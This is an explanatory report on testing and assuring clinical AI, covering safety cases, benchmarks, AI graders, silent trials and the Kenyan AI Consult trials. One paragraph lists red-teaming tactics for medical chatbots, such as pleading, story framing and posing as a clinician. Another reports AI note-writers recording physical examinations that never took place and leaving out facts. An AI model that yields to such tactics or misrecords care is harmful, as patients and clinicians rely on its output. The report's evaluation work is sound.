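The layout makes weak evidence easier to see. If the audit found three drug errors in 600 drafts, the estimated error rate would be 0.5%, as in the hazard log. But with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 1.5%. The estimate of two changed treatments a year could then range from about 0.4 to 6, even if the practices knew exactly how many errors their GPs catch.

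The evidence also has to match the claim. A supplier's test with actors reading scripts is weak evidence of how well a system will transcribe a feverish patient who mumbles. *Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (2023) addresses this by splitting the safety case in two. The first part shows that the device meets its technical requirements, and the second shows that a device meeting them gives safe and effective treatment. A note-writer could pass the first part by meeting a requirement to transcribe 99% of words correctly but fail the second, because the words it gets wrong might include "no" and "not".

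### AMLAS

Conventional software follows rules that an engineer can inspect, whereas a machine-learning model picks up its behaviour from data. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for building a safety case around such models. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide templates for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. Here are its six stages, with a hypothetical sepsis alert as the example:

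| Stage | What the team does for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Starts from a hazard to patients, late treatment of sepsis, and decides what part the model plays in preventing it |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns that into measurable limits, such as missing no more than 10% of cases in any age group |
| 3. Data | Shows that the training and test data include enough patients of each kind, such as those recovering from surgery |
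| 4. Model learning | Records how it built the model and why it chose that design |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model against the requirements on data the developers did not use |
| 6. Deployment | Tests it in the hospital's record system, including when blood results arrive late, and plans for drift |

AMLAS links each performance figure to a hazard, so a team that reports 95% sensitivity has to explain why 95% is enough for the patients concerned. NHS Digital's supplement for healthcare, last edited in February 2023, warns that a high overall score may hide poor performance on rare conditions. It also asks manufacturers to set a requirement for drift and to agree with the deployer who will monitor the model.

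AMLAS is harder to apply to a note-writing tool built on another company's LLM. The third and fourth stages depend on the team knowing the training data and how the developers built the model, but suppliers of closed LLMs rarely disclose enough about either. A manufacturer can still carry out the other stages, but would have to rely more on testing the model's outputs.

### Published cases and reviews

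Manufacturers and hospitals rarely publish their full safety cases, so the most detailed examples come from researchers. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The researchers defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving little or no fluid and no vasopressor to a patient with very low blood pressure. They then retrained the model with a penalty for those decisions and compared it with the original model and with what clinicians had done at 984,269 points in past patients' treatment.

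| Who chose the dose | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians. That is a modest gain for a model trained to avoid these decisions, especially as the count comes from the training data. A fixed rule could have blocked all four kinds of decision, although someone would still have to decide which dose to suggest instead.

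The count may also overstate how often the clinicians were wrong. They left very low blood pressure largely untreated in 53.7% of the cases that met the first definition, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, part of the definition describes reasonable care. Outsiders can make these objections only because the researchers published their definitions and counts, which is a considerable strength of the work. The researchers describe the approach as necessary but not sufficient, and they never meant this version of the AI Clinician for use on patients.

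*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, plans a fuller test of how staff use an AI system. The researchers will start with a hazard analysis, derive safety requirements for both the model and its screen, and test the system in simulated emergencies. They intend to measure staff workload and how long recognition and action take. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that AMLAS and similar methods do not fully cover how clinicians and AI work together on a diagnosis, and the planned study should help with this weakness.

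In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) asked manufacturers how AMLAS compared with their own practice. They concluded that AMLAS was clearly useful in healthcare but needed health-specific guidance, which NHS Digital later supplied. Ibrahim Habli, one of AMLAS's creators, co-wrote both this review and the AI Clinician study. An independent comparison of patient harm in services assured with and without AMLAS would be much stronger evidence.

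### Arguing only one side

A team that sets out to show that a product is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose accident model is the basis of STPA, has made this criticism of safety cases. Manufacturers have the strongest incentive to collect supporting evidence, because they need the safety case to sell the product.

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with decades of service was safe anyway. A hospital that has used an AI note-writer for a year without complaints could easily make the same assumption.

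Defenders reply that writing the case down makes it easier to challenge. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation's view that doing so exposes hidden assumptions and lets others question the evidence. This is a good reply if somebody does question it. The practices could ask a pharmacist from outside the project to spend a day looking for drug errors that the audit missed, and add any they find to the safety case. The practices also need to keep the case up to date for as long as they use the product. If a later check shows that GPs catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, the medical director should have to decide again whether six changed treatments a year are acceptable.

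Few NHS organisations seem to have enough staff to list hazards and write safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them in early 2025. Among the digital technologies with assurance data, only 17% had safety cases under both standards, and 70% had no documented assurance. These figures cover digital tools of every kind. Some staff may have considered the risks without writing them down, but outsiders would then have no safety case to challenge.

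A follow-up analysis, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found that NHS trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The average trust in the original survey used 107 digital technologies. At about 220 working days a year, that leaves less than three days a year for each technology, and many safety officers have other jobs too. The researchers want a central body to do part of the assessment, with each organisation handling its local risks. For an AI note-writer, the central body could examine the manufacturer's evidence once, and the local safety officer could spend the available time finding out what happens when the tool is used in the consulting room.

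## Testing a generative model for harmful output

A hazard log lists the outputs that could hurt a patient, and a test estimates how often the model produces them. Since many clinical questions have no single right answer, testers have to decide in advance what counts as harmful.

### Choosing cases and writing the scoring guide

Test cases should resemble the questions the service will receive, including their irrelevant details and missing information. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) drew its cases from 4,356 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Guidance on evaluation seldom requires this match. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks and judged that only 11.4% called for rigorous validation suited to the intended use. Testers should also add cases for each hazard in the hazard log but report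 those results separately, because a test with many drug-allergy cases will exaggerate how often allergies cause problems.

A scoring guide, or rubric, lists what a response to each case should and should not contain. Suppose a doctor asks about a 74-year-old with a new headache, pain on chewing and blurred vision. These suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can quickly cause blindness. The ratings below are invented, but they use the nine-point scale from Wu and colleagues' benchmark:

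| Possible advice | Rating | Error the model could make |
|---|---|---|
| Start high-dose steroids today | 9 | Severe omission |
| Order blood tests for inflammation | 8 | Moderate omission |
| Explain the side effects of steroids | 7 | Mild omission |
| Order a brain scan | 5 | None, since experts could reasonably differ |
| Treat as migraine and review in a month | 1 | Severe addition |

Testers need to count harmful additions and omissions separately. A doctor can see and question a bad recommendation, but an incomplete plan looks the same as a complete one. AI note-writers make both kinds of error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe their audit of three commercial products, two of which recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. They also cite three earlier audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of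 all errors. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a test that uses patient records, on which the highest score is 98.9% for accuracy and 64.8% for completeness.

The reference answers used to score a model can be wrong. Many tests of AI note-writers treat a clinician's own note as the correct answer. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes from two public datasets with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A hospital testing a note-writer should therefore score drafts against the recording or transcript.

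### How far clinicians agree

One doctor's rating is weak evidence of harm. According to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, two physicians commonly differ by 30–40% or more when they rate the same responses. Several clinicians should therefore rate each response without seeing the others' ratings, and the testers should publish how well the clinicians agreed.

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two doctors each call 90% of responses safe, they would agree on 82% of them even if they rated at random. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

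kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the two doctors actually agree on 90% of responses, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Written definitions of severity seem to improve agreement between graders considerably. Fox and colleagues asked pairs of AI models to grade how serious various omissions were. Agreement (kappa) was 0.18 for a pair without a written guide and 0.66 for a pair with one. The two pairs used different models and graded different omissions, so the guide may not account for all of the improvement. An independent clinician who later applied the same guide matched its grades on 9 of 12 findings and was one grade away on the other three.

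### Five kinds of test

| Test | What the model does | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Picks from a list of answers | Finding gaps in medical knowledge cheaply | Patients do not come with a list of answers |
| Scored conversations | Writes the next reply in a written exchange | Finding bad or missing advice | Nobody reacts to the reply |
| Simulated patients | Talks to an actor or another AI model | Checking whether it asks the right questions | Simulated patients may explain themselves too well |
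| Attempts to provoke failure ("red-teaming") | Responds to people trying to make it fail | Finding rare, dangerous outputs | Gives no estimate of how often they occur |
| Replay of local records | Works on a hospital's past cases | Finding problems with local drugs, abbreviations and record gaps | Cannot show how staff or patients would have responded |

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe simulated patients who withhold important details until the model asks for them. For red-teaming, they suggest pleading with the model, presenting a dangerous request as part of a story, or pretending to be a health professional. If a red team gets harmful advice in 40 of 200 attempts, it has found 40 failures to fix. The 20% rate doesn't show how often the model gives harmful advice in ordinary use, because the team was deliberately trying to elicit it.

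AI agents that can order tests or change records need to be evaluated in a simulated record. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes one such evaluation, PhysicianBench, which has 100 cases in 21 specialties. To pass, the agent must make the right changes to the record, which software checks, and meet the standards in a scoring guide for its reasoning and documentation.

Most studies of clinical LLMs do not use real patient data. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies, of which only 1,048 (23%) used such data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Exam questions and invented cases are easier to obtain and raise fewer privacy problems, but studies that use them cannot show whether a model leaves patients better or worse off.

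### HealthBench

According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by AI models, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 scoring criteria. An LLM, GPT-4.1, grades each response, which gains points for meeting criteria that describe good behavior and loses points for meeting those that describe bad behavior.

A total of this kind can hide harmful advice, so it can't serve as a harm rate. Suppose a scoring guide offers 20 points for useful content and deducts 8 for telling a patient to stop a vital blood thinner. A response that earns all 20 points but also gives the dangerous advice scores 60%, the same as a harmless response that earns only 12 points. A hospital would need the results for individual criteria to tell the two responses apart.

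HealthBench Professional, a newer version, tests answers to clinicians' questions. OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, as *MDIA* (2026) explains. About a third come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives these scores for AI models:

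| Model | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI created the benchmark, ran all these tests and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade them. *MDIA* points out the conflict of interest when a company that sells models also issues the benchmark. A small lead for OpenAI's own model therefore deserves some caution, although the conflict is not evidence that the scores are wrong.

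Researchers have also criticised the scoring guides. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to guidelines or graded evidence. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined criteria in HealthBench Professional that give full marks for "at least one of the following". Under such criteria, a response that mentions one of four warning signs can earn as much as a response that mentions all four. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that one item may sometimes be enough. When they split these criteria into separate items, scores fell by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations. Splitting all the bundled criteria, including those that demand "all of the following", lowered overall scores by only 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change the ranking of six models. The benchmark therefore looks more dependable for comparing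 models than for setting a pass mark.

### NOHARM

NOHARM, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues, measures potential harm directly. It has 100 cases in 10 specialties, and 10 variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice, such as an irrelevant past illness. Eight LLMs suggested possible actions for each case. The researchers merged duplicates, and three physicians rated each of the remaining 4,249 actions. The three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

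In one case, a patient with melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving drugs to prevent a reaction, then giving the infusion at a slower rate.

In the July 2026 version, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 recent LLMs and four clinical AI tools that search medical references before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, and every system did worse on the variants than on the original cases. The researchers calculated that recommending nothing would be potentially severe in 37% of cases, so using an imperfect system may still be better than waiting a long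 time for a specialist.

These figures assume that a doctor follows the plan exactly and adds nothing, so they are not rates of injury. The grader often counts an action as missing if the response only implies it, and many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might reasonably leave to the patient's own doctor. Both probably make the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. But the guide could be too lenient, because it may leave out an important action that none of the eight LLMs suggested. Most of the cases are puzzling but not urgent, so a low score for harm would be weak evidence that a model's advice is safe in an emergency department.

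Averages can also hide large differences between topics. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several "golden hour" scenarios but 4 on a scenario about harm reduction, where Claude Opus scored 1.

### Letting an AI model do the grading

Doctors' time is expensive, so most large tests now use an AI grader, a model that applies the scoring guide to another model's output. To check the grader, researchers have clinicians score some of the same responses and compare the results. The usual standard is that the grader should agree with clinicians as closely as clinicians agree with each other.

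Many automated graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. Across 1,410 labels, NOHARM's grader agreed with three physicians with an average kappa of 0.80, against 0.78 between the physicians themselves. HealthBench's original grader scored 0.709 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the figure for pairs of physicians. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies and found that agreement depends heavily on the task. It was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Doctors often disagree on complex reasoning too, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard for a grader on those tasks.

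A grader can also have high overall agreement with clinicians and still be useless, just as a sepsis alert that never goes off can have high overall accuracy. Testers should therefore report the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches, which requires clinicians to review a sample of the responses it passed as well.

Automated graders are especially weak at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues took accurate clinical notes and made a flawed copy of each, either removing one fact or adding or altering something. They counted how often a grader scored the flawed copy below the original. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight grader designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs did not solve the problem. Human reviewers may not have this weakness, since Fox and colleagues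 cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

The grader did better when it was given something definite to look for. With a prompt to list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each was in the note, it still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised a false alarm on 6.2% of the complete ones. Fox works for Composo, which sells AI evaluation, though these results don't support relying on AI graders alone.

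Graders of AI agents miss other kinds of errors. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of agents' work and gave the records to six graders. MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, was the only one that missed potentially dangerous overdoses. The benchmark's original scoring program accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Together, the AI graders and fixed rules that could consult the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors. There is little reason to use an LLM for something a rule can check, such as a maximum dose.

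AI graders can be more lenient or stricter than clinicians, and a hospital cannot assume which. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 responses. But in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI graders scored clinical safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. Changing the grader can also change a model's score, so scores from different graders are not comparable. When *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced HealthBench's usual grader with another model, scores on one part of the benchmark came out 6.4 points lower, while the new grader was more lenient on other criteria.

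The grader and the model under test may also share gaps in knowledge. If neither has learned about a new drug warning, the grader will pass advice that ignores it. Li and colleagues found that 27 of the 49 studies used only GPT models as graders, 13 involved no human experts, and none tested whether a grader's scores stayed stable over time. Wu and colleagues compared graders from different companies and found that Claude and Gemini still ranked OpenAI's models highest. That makes favouritism less likely but does not rule out errors that all three share. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends recording the grader's version and validating it again periodically, because a grader, like the model it grades, can change.

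### The model alone and the person using it

A chatbot can do very well when testers give it a complete description of a patient. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study in which physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant with answers written by other physicians. The reviewers rated the chatbot's answers higher and found fewer missed warning signs in them. The study did not examine what patients understood or did next.

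In a randomised study published in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three LLMs, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
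| LLMs alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using an LLM | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People using their normal sources | No worse than with an LLM | No worse than with an LLM |

People often left out important details and did not always use the model's correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these problems. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. But the models in the study could already produce the right answer in most cases, so more medical knowledge would not by itself have solved these problems.

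Doctors lose some of the benefit too. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write plans for NOHARM cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but they often left out good recommendations it gave them and scored below many AI systems working alone. A manufacturer's test of the model alone therefore cannot replace a test with the patients or professionals who will use it.

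### What a clean test can rule out

If a generative model produces no harmful output in 300 test cases, its true rate of harmful output could still be as high as about 1%. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* cases with no harmful output. A model that produced harmful output in 1% of cases would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing none in 300. A rate of 0.5% could easily give the same result.

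| Cases with no harmful output | Upper bound on the true rate | Harmful outputs this allows in 40,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 4,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 4 |

The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Running the same 300 cases ten times helps measure random variation, but it does not produce 3,000 independent cases. Variants of one case also add less information than separate cases would, because a model that does badly on one version tends to do badly on the others. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, and Wu and colleagues put the correlation between versions at 0.5 to 0.85. By a standard formula for clustered data, the tasks carry about as much information as 116 to 183 separate cases. If a model made no severe errors on any of the 1,100 tasks, the upper bound would be roughly 1.6% to 2.6%, instead of the 0.3% that the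 simple rule gives.

It also assumes that testers would notice a harmful output. If their grader caught only 36.9% of omissions, as the better prompt from Fox and colleagues did, finding no confirmed omissions in 300 notes would put the upper bound on the share of notes with an omission at about 2.7%.

Above all, the bound applies only to cases like those in the sample. Finding no harmful output in 3,000 cases from adults is almost no evidence that the model is safe for children, and testing it on doctors' typed questions reveals little about how it will respond to a frightened patient using a second language. Even a representative sample may include few people from a particular group. If 2% of the 3,000 cases concern pregnant women, the test has only 60 such cases, and the upper bound for them is 5%. A service that expects many pregnant patients would have to test more of their cases separately,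 or not use the model for them until it has.

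## Trying the service in the clinic before full use

A model can do well on stored cases and still fail in the clinic, perhaps because the hospital's data arrive in an unexpected format or because staff ignore its correct advice. Deployers can look for such problems in four stages, exposing few patients to the system until there is some evidence that it works.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | What should stop progress |
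|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial: staff treating the patients do not see the output | Accuracy on local patients, missing data, slow or absent outputs | How staff will respond | Accuracy below the agreed limit, overall or in an important patient group |
| Small supervised use: a few trained clinicians, with every output reviewed | Confusing screens, bad timing, advice that staff misread | Rare errors, or effects on patients' health | A serious error that gets past the clinician and has no reliable fix |
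| Wider use with a comparison group | Whether care or health differs with the tool | Rare harm, unless the group is enormous | More harm than in the comparison group, or too little benefit to justify the risk |
| Full use | Rare events and changes over time | What would have happened without the tool | A breach of the limits in the monitoring plan |

The team should set these limits as numbers before each stage begins, because a hospital that has spent six months preparing a launch will be tempted to accept 87% when the limit was meant to be 90%.

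### Silent trials

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which infants will need surgery. The team measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.90 on stored images and 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

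The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and more often had a blocked right kidney, but adjusting for age and affected side barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Doctors would soon have noticed a model that flagged everyone, but they might have missed a format problem that affected only one of the hospital's ultrasound machines.

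An NHS chest X-ray project used a silent trial to inform its local safety case. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team first hid the AI's output from radiologists, then used the results to configure the system and prepare its DCB0160 documents. Any team running a silent trial should decide beforehand who will contact the patient's doctor if the hidden output suggests a missed cancer.

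Silent trials are harder to arrange for a chatbot, which produces nothing until somebody asks it a question. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes one solution, from a clinic at Singapore General Hospital that assesses patients before surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual, then asked the chatbot their questions and recorded whether its answers agreed with the senior doctor's advice. This kept the chatbot from influencing their decisions, though people may ask clearer questions once they have worked out the answer.

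A supplier's claim that its product has passed a silent trial needs checking. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such evaluations and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most papers reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that a silent trial cannot directly show whether a tool saves time or changes clinical decisions, so a good result justifies only a small supervised trial.

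### The sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the health-record company Epic Systems, before outsiders had properly tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which about 12% involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

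The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics gives that doctor little new information.

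A short silent trial could have exposed the problem. Michigan had roughly 240 sepsis cases a month, so one month would have been enough to measure a miss rate of 67% to within about six percentage points.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) assessed this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The study compared the sites at the alert threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

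| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began before a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a hospital still cannot copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row of the table covers patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. If these patients count as missed, the share caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%, although doctors may have recognised many of them without the model's help.

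Staff saw the alerts during the study, which may have made the new model look better than it was. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so the distortion was probably small.

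By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health organisations still used the first. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools, not only those for sepsis, had lower and more variable accuracy in independent tests than in the company's own figures.

### Small supervised use in Kenya

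The fullest published account of an LLM moving through these stages comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its record system. Pressing a button sent the details of a visit, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model, which returned advice.

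*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team soon audited 100 random cases. One had too little documentation to judge, and the team rated none of the tool's responses in the other 99 as harmful. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months and that 99.5% of the ratings clinicians gave it were positive.

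Penda later rebuilt AI Consult to check each visit automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Trying the new version exposed faults that written cases would not have revealed. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. At one point, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the unfinished note, which could produce repeated red alerts. Engineers fixed this before the wider study.

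### What the larger audit found

A larger audit of the first version makes the early results look much less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024.

| Finding | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's original notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% |
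| LLM gave harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| Final record reflected the harmful advice, fully or partly | 67 | 4.6% |
| LLM helped reduce an existing risk, fully or partly | 118 | 8.0% |

If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the probability of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000, so chance can't explain the earlier result. Most likely, the two groups of reviewers judged harm differently. The cases that the physicians judged harmful included 37 in which the LLM had omitted an important possible diagnosis, which Penda's team might not have called actively harmful. A hospital should agree on its definition of harm, with examples, before a small trial. Otherwise, finding no harm may mean only that the reviewers were lenient.

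The physicians may also have been too strict. They classed 37 of the 115 harmful responses as major, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of those. A later check found that many of the 37 were matters of judgement and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes.

The audit's most worrying comparison may exaggerate how readily clinicians accept bad advice. Clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. However, if the LLM endorsed a clinician's wrong treatment, the clinician could "follow" that advice by keeping the plan unchanged, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing it.

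Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice, but if that advice reached only 67 final records, the true injury rate among such cases could still be as high as about 4%. The audit also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients were better or worse off overall. Subtracting 67 from 118 would be misleading, because one fatal drug error could outweigh many small improvements. The audit covered only the tool's longest form of advice, while clinicians mostly chose a shorter summary.

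### Comparing clinicians with and without the tool

After rebuilding AI Consult, Penda gave it to about half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Some of this difference may reflect better note-taking, since reviewers can easily assume that care missing from the notes was never given. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

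A randomised trial then examined patients' health more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

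Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means that treatment failure was less likely with the LLM, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. The researchers estimated that the LLM's effect was between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

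In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the LLM. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases, so a better model alone might not help patients much.

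Across both groups, 27 patients went into hospital and 6 died. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult.

### Why the crude and adjusted results disagree

The crude failure rate was slightly higher with the LLM, but the adjusted result leaned towards fewer failures with it. This is most likely because some clinics had far more patients in one group than the other. The researchers randomised clinicians across the whole network, and each clinic had only about six, so the groups could easily be uneven within a clinic. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients with the LLM and 401 without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

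This can reverse a result, as an invented example with two clinics shows. Clinic A has sicker patients and, by chance, more clinicians with the LLM.

| | With LLM | Without LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 in 400 (0.75%) | 10 in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Total | 33 in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The LLM group does better at both clinics but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is common. This is called Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion and gives an odds ratio of about 0.75.

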